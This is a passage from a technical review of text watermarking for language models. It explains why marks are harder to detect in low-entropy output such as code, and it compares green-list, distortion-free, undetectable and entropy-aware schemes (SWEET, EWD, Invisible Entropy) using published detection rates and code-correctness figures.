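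DAWA, a token-level scheme by He and colleagues, was meant to narrow the gap. Its detector uses a smaller language model to estimate the original model's probabilities. On Llama2-13B's answers to questions, it detected 99.7% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 99.1% for Aaronson's scheme and 97.4% for the green-list scheme. These answers were prose, and every method did well on them, so we can infer little about code from the result. HeavyWater and SimplexWater, which Tsur and colleagues designed for low-entropy text, also work one token at a time.

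### Undetectable watermarks

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) set a stricter standard than freedom from distortion. They call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model from the original, however many prompts they send. Someone with the key can still detect the mark.

Aaronson's scheme does not meet this standard. Its random numbers repeat whenever the last few tokens do, so a user who repeats a prompt can notice that the answers vary too little. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that every undetectable scheme is distortion-free. But a scheme that is distortion-free for a single response may still be detectable over several.

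Christ and colleagues state their condition in terms of empirical entropy, −log₂ p(y), which measures how unlikely the model was to write the text it actually wrote. In the earlier example, the standard answer has an empirical entropy of 1 bit and each of the other texts has 41 bits. A detector may therefore be able to recognise the other texts, whatever the model's average entropy is.

Their scheme works on binary digits. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens needs about 17 digits per token. In the simpler of their two versions, the steps are:

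1. The software generates the beginning of the response as usual and adds up its empirical entropy until the total reaches λ bits. The number λ, called the security parameter, sets how safe the scheme is.
2. This opening is now so unlikely to recur that it can serve as a unique label for the response.
3. For each later digit, the software computes a number u between 0 and 1 from the key, the label and the position. It writes 1 if u is no greater than the model's probability for 1, and writes 0 otherwise.
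4. The detector tries every possible opening as the label. It gives each remaining digit a score of ln(1/u) for a 1 or ln(1/(1 − u)) for a 0, and flags the text if the total over n digits exceeds n + λ√n.

As in Aaronson's scheme, each score in unmarked text has a mean and standard deviation of 1. In marked text, every bit of entropy raises the expected total by 0.69, so the entropy has to grow with the square root of the length to stand out from the noise. Christ and colleagues prove that the detector almost never misses a response of L digits with an empirical entropy of at least

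(4 / ln 2) × λ × √L

or about 5.8λ√L bits. A second version, which can recognise an unedited excerpt from a longer response, needs twice as much. The only unproved assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The 200-token program falls far short of this condition. It is 3,400 digits long, so the noise in the total score has a standard deviation of about 58. Its 54.5 bits of entropy would raise the score by only 38, even if the opening used none of them. A more compact encoding of the tokens would reduce the noise, as Christ and colleagues note.

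The formal guarantee requires even more entropy. The bound on the false positive rate is L × (4/5)^λ, and keeping it below one in a thousand for L = 3,400 digits requires λ = 68. The required entropy is then about 22,900 bits, many times more than 3,400 digits can hold on average. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows with length than for estimating it for any particular program.

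Christ and colleagues prove that no undetectable scheme can mark outputs with low empirical entropy, because these outputs appear so often that a user would notice a change in their frequency. It is less clear whether the required entropy has to grow with the length of the output. They describe a scheme in which it doesn't, but that scheme lacks the guarantee against false positives, and they leave open whether a scheme can have that guarantee without the requirement growing with length.

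Error correction can help a watermark get past forced passages, but only if the rest of the text leaves enough choice. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that embeds a cryptographic signature in the text and uses an error-correcting code to make up for digits that the software could not place in low-entropy stretches.

### One bit per token

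Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme can work even when tokens have less than one bit of entropy on average, but only if a long block of the text is left completely unedited. Later undetectable schemes tolerate scattered edits but need much more entropy per token, and the amount grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) presents a scheme without this dependence on vocabulary size. It requires a sufficiently long stretch of text in which a fixed share of the tokens, such as one in ten, have at least one bit of empirical entropy each.

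Their method uses a pseudorandom code, an idea that Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. The code produces strings of binary digits that look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after many digits have changed. A secret hash function assigns 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary, and each position in the text corresponds to one digit of the code. At each position, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution. If their hash values differ, it writes the token that matches the digit. If the values are the same, it picks one of the two at random.

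This is much like a single match in SynthID-Text's tournament, and the same formula gives the chance that a token matches its digit. That chance averages 52.3% in the 200-token program, so nearly half of the digits are wrong before anyone edits the text. Even a detector given the exact digits would need to count matches over about 7,400 tokens of such code to reach an expected z-score of 4. The theorem shows that a mark is possible at one bit per token, but not that it can be detected in short programs.

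The edits that the watermark survives depend on the assumptions:

| Edits covered | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Random substitutions of just under half the tokens | Learning parity with noise is very hard |
| The same, plus random deletions of any fixed share below 100% | The same, and the prompt is "natural" |
| The same substitutions and deletions, for any prompt | A stronger binary pseudorandom code, which nobody has yet constructed |
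| A small fixed share of edits of any kind, chosen by an attacker | The "permuted codes" conjecture, and enough one-bit tokens across the whole output |

Learning parity with noise is the problem of recovering a hidden string of binary digits from equations about sums of its digits when some of the equations are wrong. The proof assumes that every algorithm that solves this problem takes nearly exponential time. The conjecture about permuted codes is newer and less standard.

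"Random" here means that chance determines which positions change, though an attacker may decide in advance how to replace each token, for example with a synonym. Many edits to code don't fit this description. Renaming a variable changes every occurrence of it, and a formatting tool inserts and removes symbols according to fixed rules. Only the last row of the table covers edits like these, and the rate of edits it allows shrinks roughly with the fourth power of the share of one-bit tokens. If one token in ten has a bit of entropy, that suggests about one edit per 10,000 tokens, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors.

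The assumption of natural prompts is also strong, since it means that mismatches between the text and the code behave like independent random errors. In the longer version of their paper, Mazor and colleagues call a strict form of this assumption "rather unrealistic" because it would require uncorrelated tokens with consistently high entropy, and ordinary language has neither property. Programs seem even less likely to satisfy it because they contain forced symbols and repeated names.

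A watermark that survives edits also requires more entropy in the text, as Mazor and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose a text consists of 2L tokens, each equally likely to be "Zero" or "One". By changing up to L of them, an editor can turn the text into at least half of all possible sequences. A detector that still recognised the watermark after any such edit would flag a random sequence at least half of the time.

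### What a scheme can give up

The general limit depends on three conditions, any of which a designer can relax: the watermark does not distort the model's output, the false positive rate applies to every text, and the detector tests one output at a time.

He and colleagues calculate how much distorting the output can improve detection. They measure distortion by total variation distance, the smallest share of outputs that would have to change to turn the original distribution into the marked one. A distortion of ε raises the limit on the detection rate by at most ε. In the list of primes example, for 90% of the marked answers to be detected at α = 0.001, the software would have to give a different answer at least 89.9% of the time. It would also need at least 899 different replacements, because each text can contribute no more than 0.1% to the detection rate.

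Whether this does harm depends on the replacements. Total variation distance treats a harmless change from `sum` to `total` the same as a change that breaks the program. A list of primes has few acceptable alternatives apart from changes in spacing or wording, but a program may have many correct versions to which the model gives little probability. The green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues doesn't check whether the distortion it introduces is harmful. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) describes most existing schemes as solving the same problem, maximizing the expected score within a limit on distortion. They define that limit differently, and the choice affects the quality and variety of the text as well as the strength of the watermark.

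A provider could also allow more false positives. In the example with eight answers, raising α from 0.1% to 10% raises the limit on detection from 0.8% to 80%, but the detector would falsely accuse one in ten people who wrote any of those answers. A provider could instead limit the average false positive rate over typical human writing and allow a higher rate for particular texts. The average might then be low even if the detector repeatedly accused people who had written the same common function.

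Pooling several outputs avoids both drawbacks. Four independent answers, each chosen from eight equally likely ones, have 4,096 possible combinations, or 12 bits of entropy. At α = 0.001, the general limit then allows a detection rate of 100%, compared with 0.8% for a single answer. The investigator must have good reason to think that the four answers share a source. A positive result applies to the set as a whole, so if a person wrote some of the answers, it cannot show which ones the model wrote.

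## How much weaker is the mark on code than on prose in experiments?

Gu, Du and Grundy report in *SSG* (2026) that, with the same model and settings, a green-list detector found 81% of marked web texts but only 21% of the marked programs in one collection and 13% in another. Low entropy explains part of this gap, but the programs were also short, and few experiments separate the effect of entropy from that of length.

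### Measured entropy of code and prose

In 2012, before large language models, *On the Naturalness of Software* showed that code is even more predictable than ordinary text, according to *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025). It used n-gram models, which predict the next token by counting which tokens usually follow the last few. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that with such models, the entropy of Java is 3 to 4 bits per token lower than that of English. A gap of 2 to 5 bits also appeared with other programming languages, with German and Spanish, and with the neural networks of the time.

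Strict grammar only partly explains why code is more predictable than English. Code remained more predictable even when researchers accounted for the full grammatical structure of both. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) suggests that programmers also choose to write more repetitively than people do in English.

Most of the remaining choice is in the names. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares Python written by human programmers and by ChatGPT, again using n-gram models. The human code had 5.06 bits per token and ChatGPT's had 5.26. With the differences between names removed, the figures fell to about 0.95 and 0.82, so names accounted for roughly four fifths of the total. An n-gram model exaggerates this share because its context is too short to include a name introduced fifty lines earlier.

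A watermark depends on the entropy of the model that writes the code, which can be very low. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) measures this entropy for models writing GPU kernels (small programs for graphics chips). For one type of kernel, written in six code formats, mean entropy ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 per token. That would be 0.08 to 0.35 bits if the calculation used natural logarithms. A choice between two tokens has 0.08 bits of entropy when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.47 bits when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

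These averages combine many forced tokens with a few where the model had several plausible options. *EARL* (2025) examines more than 210,000 tokens of hardware-description code, which specifies a chip's design. Entropy was concentrated in the tokens that determined the circuit's structure, while the syntax between them was almost certain. A keyword such as `begin` could be forced in one place and uncertain in another, so a list of predictable tokens would not reliably identify the forced positions.

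Prose also varies in predictability. Poems are harder to predict than web text or Wikipedia articles, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). As a model sees more of a text, it can predict a growing share of the next tokens with near certainty.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant removes much of the remaining choice between tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average entropy. In Llama models, this training typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of a response, it could fall from 12 to 1.2 (3.6 bits to 0.26). Their main tasks included news and story writing but no programming. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*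 (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning steadily lowers the entropy of a response's first token and makes a model's outputs more alike.

Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy of some token choices much more than others. At a temperature of 0.3, a 0.9/0.1 split between two tokens becomes about 0.9993/0.0007, and its entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.008 bits. A choice among four equally likely tokens has 2 bits of entropy at any temperature. Yang and colleagues found that sampling settings affect assistant models less than base models, because assistant models already have fewer plausible next tokens.

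### Detection rates on the same model

Gu and colleagues tested the green-list scheme on Llama-3-8B with half the vocabulary green and a bias of δ = 2. The model could write up to 512 tokens. The prose came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and from CNN and Daily Mail news articles. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the programming problems came from MBPP and HumanEval. The detection threshold was meant to give a false positive rate of 1%:

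| Type of output | Marked texts flagged | Unmarked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 81.0% | 3.0% |
| News (CNN/Daily Mail) | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.6% | 5.3% |
| Code (MBPP) | 21.1% | 13.6% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 13.4% | 8.5% |

The last column shows how often the detector flagged Llama's output without a watermark. The rate exceeds 1% in most rows, presumably because the researchers set the threshold on human-written text. The detector flagged marked HumanEval programs only 5 percentage points more often than Llama's unmarked ones, compared with 78 points for web text. A detector that separates marked code from human code may therefore be responding partly to patterns in the model's code and only partly to the watermark.

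Results on code also depend on the model. With the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the same scheme had detection rates of 22.0% on HumanEval and 37.8% on MBPP, while fewer than 2% of unmarked programs were above the threshold. These rates are still well below those for Llama's prose, but the mark was much clearer than in Llama's code.

SynthID-Text, which is closer to what Google and Anthropic use, also did badly on code. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public distortion-free version of SynthID-Text on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems, generating ten programs for each problem. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens. At 400 tokens, it found 59% of those from Gemma and 56% of those from Llama.

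AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Prose reached an AUROC of 0.78 on Gemma and 0.82 on Llama, while code reached only 0.55 and 0.57. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector can tell those versions apart.

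A company's own detector may do better than these results. Nemecek and colleagues scored each text by a simple average, although the public software also includes a trained detector. Nobody outside Google and Anthropic can check which settings they use or how well their detectors perform.

### The signature-filtering study

The largest side-by-side test gives a less obvious result. Hong, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Signature filtering*, compared four schemes on 50,000 web texts from C4 and 50,000 Python samples from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from public repositories. They gave the model the first 30 tokens of each text and had it write the next 200, so code and prose had the same length. The schemes were:

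- the ordinary green-list scheme;
- SWEET, a variant that ignores predictable tokens;
- Unigram, which gives each token one permanent colour, whatever comes before it;
- EXP, which is Aaronson's exponential sampling.

The large comparison used OPT-1.3B and deliberately weak marks, with a bias of δ = 0.5 for the three colour-based schemes and a temperature of 0.3 for EXP. The detectors had fixed thresholds: z ≥ 4 for the colour-based schemes and a nominal false positive rate of one in 10,000 for EXP. Each cell below gives the detection rate followed by the measured false positive rate, both rounded to whole percentages:

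| Scheme | Code, no filter | Prose, no filter | Code, one filter | Prose, one filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 10% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 89% / 1% | 83% / 6% |
| SWEET | 10% / 0% | 8% / 0% | 69% / 0% | 57% / 0% |
| Unigram | 18% / 5% | 11% / 0% | 62% / 9% | 54% / 1% |
| EXP | 31% / 0% | 61% / 0% | 32% / 0% | 62% / 0% |

Without the filter, only EXP did worse on code, where its detection rate was about half its rate on prose. The green-list and SWEET marks were too weak to properly test whether entropy made a difference. If half the vocabulary is green and δ is 0.5, only 62% of tokens would be green even if the model always had unlimited, equally likely candidates. The expected z-score for 200 tokens would then be about 3.5, below the threshold of 4, so most marked texts fail the test whether they are code or prose.

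Unigram's higher detection rate on code is also misleading because programs repeat the same tokens many times, and Unigram gives a token the same colour every time it appears. Some programs therefore have a large excess of green tokens by chance, which also explains why the detector flagged 5% of unmarked programs.

Using OPT-1.3B may narrow the gap further, because the next-token predictions of this small general-purpose model from 2022 were probably less certain on code than a modern coding model's would be. Hong and colleagues measured detection but did not test whether the code worked.

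#### What the filter adds

The filter is a list of short phrases, called a signature, that tend to weaken the evidence for a watermark. The detector runs the usual test, and if the text fails, it deletes every listed phrase and tests what is left, as long as at least 30 tokens remain. An optimisation program compiles the list from about 1,000 training texts, choosing phrases so that as many marked texts as possible pass after the deletions.

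In one English example, the filter removed 49% of a marked passage and raised its z-score from 1.63 to 6.67. It also raised the score of an unmarked passage from −0.14 to 1.66. When the hash uses only one preceding token, a pair such as "of the" has the same colour in human writing as in marked text. Deleting pairs that are usually red therefore raises the green share of both kinds of text.

The study's abstract reports gains from 8–31% without filtering to 78–99% with it. The 99% figures come from a test with 50 filters, each trained on a different group of 1,000 texts, so every test text had been used to train one of the filters. The detector also took the highest score from all 50, and the green-list scheme's false positive rate on prose rose to 17%. The table above gives results from a harder test, in which a single filter trained on the first 1,000 texts was applied to all 50,000.

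Some of that improvement comes from accepting more false positives. Suppose the z-scores of marked texts follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the ordinary green-list threshold until it flagged 6% of unmarked prose would raise detection from 9% to roughly 85%, about the same as the filter's 83%. On code, lowering the threshold to a 1% false positive rate would give roughly 65%, compared with 89% for the filter. By this rough estimate, the filter does help on code, but by much less than the full rise from 10% to 89%.

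A single filter added just one percentage point for EXP, the only scheme that was clearly weaker on code than on prose. Hong and colleagues explain that the useful phrases are longer in this scheme and vary more between groups of texts. Filters also depend on the watermark key, so a provider would have to compute new ones whenever it changed the key.

The study includes the MBPP and HumanEval benchmarks and five larger models with up to 14 billion parameters. Detection without a filter again fell quickly as the marks weakened. The best phrase length depended more on the watermarking scheme than on the model. Two-token phrases worked best for the green-list scheme.

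### What the benchmarks leave out

The programs in MBPP and HumanEval are very short, averaging 80 tokens in MBPP and 180 in HumanEval, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). In the SynthID-Text experiment, fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens. A source file can be many times longer, and a repository may contain thousands of files.

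By a rough estimate, AUROC values of 0.55 and 0.57 imply that programs would have to be about 170 and 90 times as long, respectively, for the detector to find half of the marked ones at a 1% false positive rate. This assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked code grows with the square root of length. For programs that start at 100 tokens, that is about 17,000 and 9,000 tokens. Some large source files reach that length, and a repository easily can.

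The real requirement could be higher. The same square-root rule predicts a rise in prose detection from 39% at 200 tokens to about 72% at 400, but Nemecek and colleagues measured only 56% to 59%. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, and later parts of a program often reuse names set earlier. Ten thousand tokens of code may therefore offer less than a hundred times as much choice as a 100-token function.

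The exercises also leave out some of the choices that are most useful for carrying a mark. A HumanEval prompt already contains the function's name, its parameters and a description of what it does. In a new project, the model would choose many of these itself and might write comments as well. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* gives an MBPP example in which new variable names were enough to make the watermark detectable while the program remained correct. Llama-3.1-8B produced it by rewriting a finished function at a temperature of 1.4, using Aaronson's scheme.

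The choice of models may bias the results in the opposite direction. Most of these tests use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which often fail the exercises. Without a watermark, Llama-3-8B solved 34% of the HumanEval problems in the test by Gu and colleagues. In *PromptMark* (2026), the commercial models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 solved between 86% and 96%. A model that can solve a problem is likely to be more certain of each token, so detection on short functions could be even worse with current models. *PromptMark* does not test this, because its watermark comes from instructions in the prompt and does not change the sampling step.

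Researchers still test newer schemes on the same programming exercises. *RMCW* (2026) evaluates its method on Llama-3.1-8B and MBPP, whose 974 problems are meant for entry-level programmers. None of the experiments in this section tested a complete repository or code that an AI agent had written over many steps. Agents often change a few lines in an existing file, so the marked tokens may be scattered among code by people or other models. So it is unclear how well a detector would work on much of the code that AI now produces.

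### Mathematics, translation and other constrained text

If low entropy causes the weakness, prose with tightly constrained content should show it too. Translation is a good test because the source text determines the meaning and much of the wording. In *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) had a model translate passages of 8 to 10 sentences from German into English. At a 1% false positive rate, the green-list detector found only 11% of the marked translations, compared with 92% of open-ended news continuations. The two tasks used different models, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is large and the translated passages were not especially short.

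They also tested single-sentence translations, summaries of news articles and MBPP programs. The green-list detector found 37% of the marked translations, 30% of the marked summaries and 31% of the marked programs, but these rates are not directly comparable because the false positive rates differed. Only 57% of the translations it flagged were marked, compared with 85% of the flagged summaries and 88% of the flagged programs. If the tests contained equal numbers of marked and human texts, the false positive rate was about 27% for translations, 5% for summaries and 4% for programs. Single-sentence translation was therefore the hardest case, despite having the highest detection rate. The small number of tokens in a sentence must explain some of this difficulty.

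In the Llama results of Gu and colleagues, the detection rate for mathematics was 64%, between the rates for prose and code. This makes sense because a worked solution combines sentences of explanation with calculations that leave little choice in what to write. With DeepSeekMath-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, the rate was only 42%.

In *WaterMod*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) found a less consistent pattern with the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They confirmed that its token entropy was lower on mathematics and code than on web text, but SynthID-Text had an AUROC of 0.98 on mathematics, 0.94 on prose and 0.67 on code. The green-list scheme scored 0.44 on mathematics, 0.81 on prose and 0.72 on code.

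These figures deserve less weight because Park and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes the randomness that SynthID-Text needs. They also compared marked model output with human writing, so ordinary differences between the two could raise or lower the scores. Two other schemes scored well below 0.5 even on prose, meaning that human texts usually looked more watermarked than the marked ones.

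There is less evidence on structured data and short factual answers. Gu and colleagues name JSON, SQL and HTML as low-entropy formats but did not test them. Nemecek and colleagues expect a faint mark in structured output and short factual answers because of their low entropy, but they tested only open-ended prose and code. A JSON file with fixed field names and values copied from a database would leave a model almost no choice in what to write, while one with long product descriptions could carry a mark in those descriptions.

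## Can generators and detectors be adapted to predictable text?

Several schemes adapted to low-entropy text detect far more marked code than the ordinary green-list test. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best of them detected only about half of the marked programs in two collections of short exercises. Most of these schemes also have to run a language model during detection, unlike the ordinary test.

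### Marking only the uncertain tokens

SWEET, short for Selective Watermarking via Entropy Thresholding, does not watermark predictable tokens. Lee and colleagues show why with an example in which the model would have correctly written `sum` after `return`. The ordinary green-list scheme had put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed.

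SWEET adds one test to the green-list procedure:

1. The software calculates the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. If the entropy is above a threshold, the software splits the vocabulary into green and red lists and adds the bias δ as usual.
3. Otherwise, it draws the token from the model's own distribution.
4. The detector later runs a language model over the text to recalculate the entropy at each position. It drops every token that does not exceed the threshold and computes the z-score from the rest.

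Dropping tokens helps only if the watermark is enough stronger in the remaining ones to make up for the shorter text. Dropping 90% of the tokens divides the square root of the text's length by 3.2, so the average surplus of green tokens per position has to rise by more than that factor. In the 200-token program, the surplus rises by a factor of 6.7, so counting only the 20 free tokens raises the expected z-score from 1.3 to 2.8. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this condition in terms of spike entropy.

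A threshold that is too high excludes tokens that would help detection. In the paper's tests, detection improved as the threshold rose, then peaked and declined, while code quality kept improving towards that of the unmarked model because the software altered fewer choices.

Leaving the forced tokens unbiased also allows a stronger bias on the free ones, but the benefit is limited. Even if the bias were strong enough to select a green candidate whenever one was available, 20 free choices among four candidates each would give an expected z-score of only 3.9.

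#### Detection and working code

Researchers usually measure the damage to code with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. They generate n attempts, count the number c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average the result over all problems. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that pass. If 6 of 20 attempts at a problem are correct, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 87%.

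Lee and colleagues tested SWEET on StarCoder, an open programming model with 15.5 billion parameters. They used problems from HumanEval, MBPP and the data-science collection DS-1000, with human-written solutions as the unmarked texts. Both schemes depend on the size of the green list and the strength of the bias, so the researchers tried many combinations. The table gives the settings with the best detection that kept pass@1 at roughly 90% or more of its unmarked value. The false positive rate was below 5%.

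| Collection | Unmarked pass@1 | Green-list pass@1 | Green-list detection | SWEET pass@1 | SWEET detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

For a similar loss of quality, SWEET detected two to three times as many marked programs as the ordinary scheme. The ordinary scheme can also reach high detection rates, but only by making more programs fail. At a stronger setting, it detected 79.3% of the DS-1000 programs, but pass@1 fell from 26.3% to 8.6%. SWEET's strong setting detected 64.9%, with pass@1 at 18.8%.

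The individual rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues picked the best settings after seeing the results on the same problems, whereas a provider has to fix its settings in advance. The comparison between the two schemes is more reliable, since both had this advantage.

SWEET's lead over the green-list scheme varied with the type of program. It detected 81.7% of C++ functions, against 60.4% for the green-list scheme. On Java, it detected slightly less, 45.7% against 51.8%, but more of its programs worked. On ClassEval, where the model writes a whole Python class, SWEET detected 92% and the green-list scheme 84%. Both schemes probably did better there because classes are longer.

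Raising the temperature can also strengthen the mark, because it makes the model's output less predictable. Lee and colleagues tried this with EXP-EDIT, a distortion-free scheme. Detection rose from 8.5% of the HumanEval programs at the low temperature they used for code to 42.7% at a temperature of 1. But the higher temperature alone cut the unmarked model's pass@1 from 33.4% to 18.3%.

SWEET assumes that high-entropy tokens are safe to change. *Marking Code Without Breaking It* disputes this because keywords and other tokens critical to the syntax often have the highest entropy. At the start of a line, for example, `for`, `if` and `return` may all be likely, but replacing one with another changes what the program does. The paper's own scheme, STONE, marks only tokens that are not part of the syntax, so it belongs with the methods that use a program's grammar.

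### Weighting tokens by entropy

Entropy-based Watermark Detection (EWD) changes the detection test but not the generator. Lu and colleagues designed it partly to correct a weakness in SWEET's detector. That detector drops the most predictable tokens and counts the rest equally, so a token just above the threshold counts as much as one with dozens of good alternatives.

EWD keeps every token but gives it a weight W, equal to its spike entropy minus the lowest value that spike entropy can take. A completely forced token has a weight of zero. The new score is

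z′ = (sum of W over green tokens − γ × sum of W over all tokens) / √(γ(1 − γ) × sum of W²)

In unmarked text, a token is green with probability γ regardless of its weight. The score therefore still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a given threshold has the same theoretical false positive rate as before.

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a choice among four equal candidates has a weight of 0.272, and a 0.99/0.01 split has a weight of 0.007. The 200-token program gets an expected score of 2.8, the same as when the detector drops the 180 nearly forced tokens. No other weights based on each position's entropy would do noticeably better, so when there are only two kinds of token, weighting has no real advantage over a good threshold. Its benefit has to come from the intermediate tokens in real code and from not having to choose a threshold. SWEET's threshold needs some tuning, which Lu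 and colleagues say requires samples of human code.

Lu and colleagues estimate the benefit for 200-token texts that follow the low-entropy distribution they fitted. SWEET's detector keeps only 24 of those 200 tokens. At a threshold of z > 2, the ordinary test would miss 84% of watermarked texts, SWEET's detector 42% and EWD 33%. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume that each text has only the minimum number of green tokens guaranteed by the spike-entropy bound.

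Their experiment isolates the effect of the detector. StarCoder wrote programs with the ordinary green-list watermark, using γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a temperature of 0.7, and all three detectors then examined the same programs. Pass@1 was 31.0% on HumanEval and 30.4% on MBPP regardless of the detector. The detection rates were:

| Detector | HumanEval, 1% false positives | HumanEval, 5% | MBPP, 1% | MBPP, 5% |
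|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary green-list | 33.1% | 41.4% | 11.5% | 34.8% |
| SWEET's detector | 45.5% | 66.7% | 40.9% | 65.0% |
| EWD | 46.6% | 69.2% | 56.7% | 74.4% |

Most of the improvement on HumanEval comes from discounting forced tokens, whatever the method. At the 1% level, EWD leads SWEET's detector by about one percentage point, or perhaps two programs out of 164. On MBPP, EWD's finer weighting makes a clear difference. The weighting also doesn't weaken detection on prose. On web text from OPT-1.3B at the same 1% level, the ordinary test found 98.5% of the marked passages, while EWD and SWEET's detector found all of them.

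SWEET's 66.7% on HumanEval is lower than the 83.5% that Lee and colleagues reported, because here the generator also marked forced tokens and the settings were not chosen for the best result. EWD can recover evidence from a marked program, but it cannot repair any damage the generator did to the code.

### The detector needs the model and the prompt

SWEET and EWD need the entropy at each position as well as the text and the key. That entropy depends on the model and on all the text before that position, including the user's prompt.

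The test takes little computation. Lu and colleagues measured 0.083 seconds to test a 200-token text, compared with 0.039 seconds for the ordinary test and 9.5 seconds to generate the text. The greater difficulty is that anyone running the detector needs a copy of the model, and companies that sell access to their models have good reason not to hand out copies. The company could run the test itself, but it would then have to process every submitted text with the model that might have written it.

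The prompt is harder still to obtain. A teacher who set a programming exercise may know what the student asked the model, but someone who finds a suspicious function in a repository usually won't. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the MBPP test with a general prompt that merely asked for a solution. They report F1 scores, which combine detection with false alarms. Converted to detection rates at 5% false positives, and assuming equal numbers of marked and human programs, their results are approximately:

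| Detector | With the original prompt | With a general prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary green-list | 35% | 35% |
| SWEET's detector | 65% | 43% |
| EWD | 74% | 45% |

Without the original prompt, EWD loses about three quarters of its advantage over the ordinary test. This is consistent with the prompt having already fixed the function's name and the format of its output. A detector that lacks the prompt would treat these tokens as freely chosen and give them a high weight.

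A detector can use a smaller model in place of the original, with mixed success. Lee and colleagues generated programs with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and found that detection performance dropped little when they used the 7-billion-parameter version for detection. They note that both versions were trained on the same data, which may be why their entropy estimates agreed so well.

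#### Invisible Entropy

A detector does not need the exact entropy to decide whether to count a token. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, therefore trained a small predictor to answer only the yes-or-no question of whether the next token's entropy is below a threshold. It works as follows:

1. The software converts the preceding tokens back into plain text and splits them up again for a small embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. This lets the method work with models that divide text into tokens differently.
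2. A small neural network uses those numbers to predict whether the next token will have low or high entropy.
3. The generator marks only the tokens with predicted high entropy, and the detector counts only those.
4. A search chooses the threshold for each text. It starts at 1.5 and goes down in steps of 0.3, stopping when the next step would mark a larger share of the tokens but produce fewer green ones.

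The embedding model and the predictor together have 130 million parameters, less than 1% of StarCoder's 15.5 billion. The next table compares them with the other detectors on StarCoder's programs. The false positive rate was below 5%. Without a watermark, StarCoder's pass@1 was 33.4% on HumanEval and 37.8% on MBPP.

| Method | Model used for entropy | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval detection | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP detection |
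|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary green-list | none | 25.3% | 65.2% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| SWEET | 15.5 billion | 30.1% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 53.6% |
| SWEET | 1 billion | 25.3% | 61.5% | 29.3% | 48.7% |
| EWD | 15.5 billion | 29.5% | 78.0% | 29.3% | 67.8% |
| EWD | 1 billion | 29.5% | 74.5% | 29.3% | 56.7% |
| Invisible Entropy | 0.13 billion | 29.4% | 78.7% | 30.1% | 53.4% |

On HumanEval, the small predictor does as well as the full model. On MBPP, it matches SWEET's detection rate but detects fewer programs than EWD. The ordinary scheme has the highest detection rate there, but it breaks more than a third of the programs that would otherwise have worked.

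A rough predictor is good enough, which is a little surprising. It correctly classified 81% to 87% of the tokens in MBPP, whose training problems it had learned from, and 67% to 76% of those in HumanEval. These figures may overstate its skill. Most tokens in code have low entropy, so a predictor that always predicted "low" might also score well.

Invisible Entropy mainly saves memory and lets the provider give the predictor to an outside party without sharing the model. The provider first has to train the predictor on entropy values from its own model. The method saves little time, since processing HumanEval took 100 seconds with Invisible Entropy, 111 with SWEET and 119 with EWD, compared with 56 for the ordinary test.

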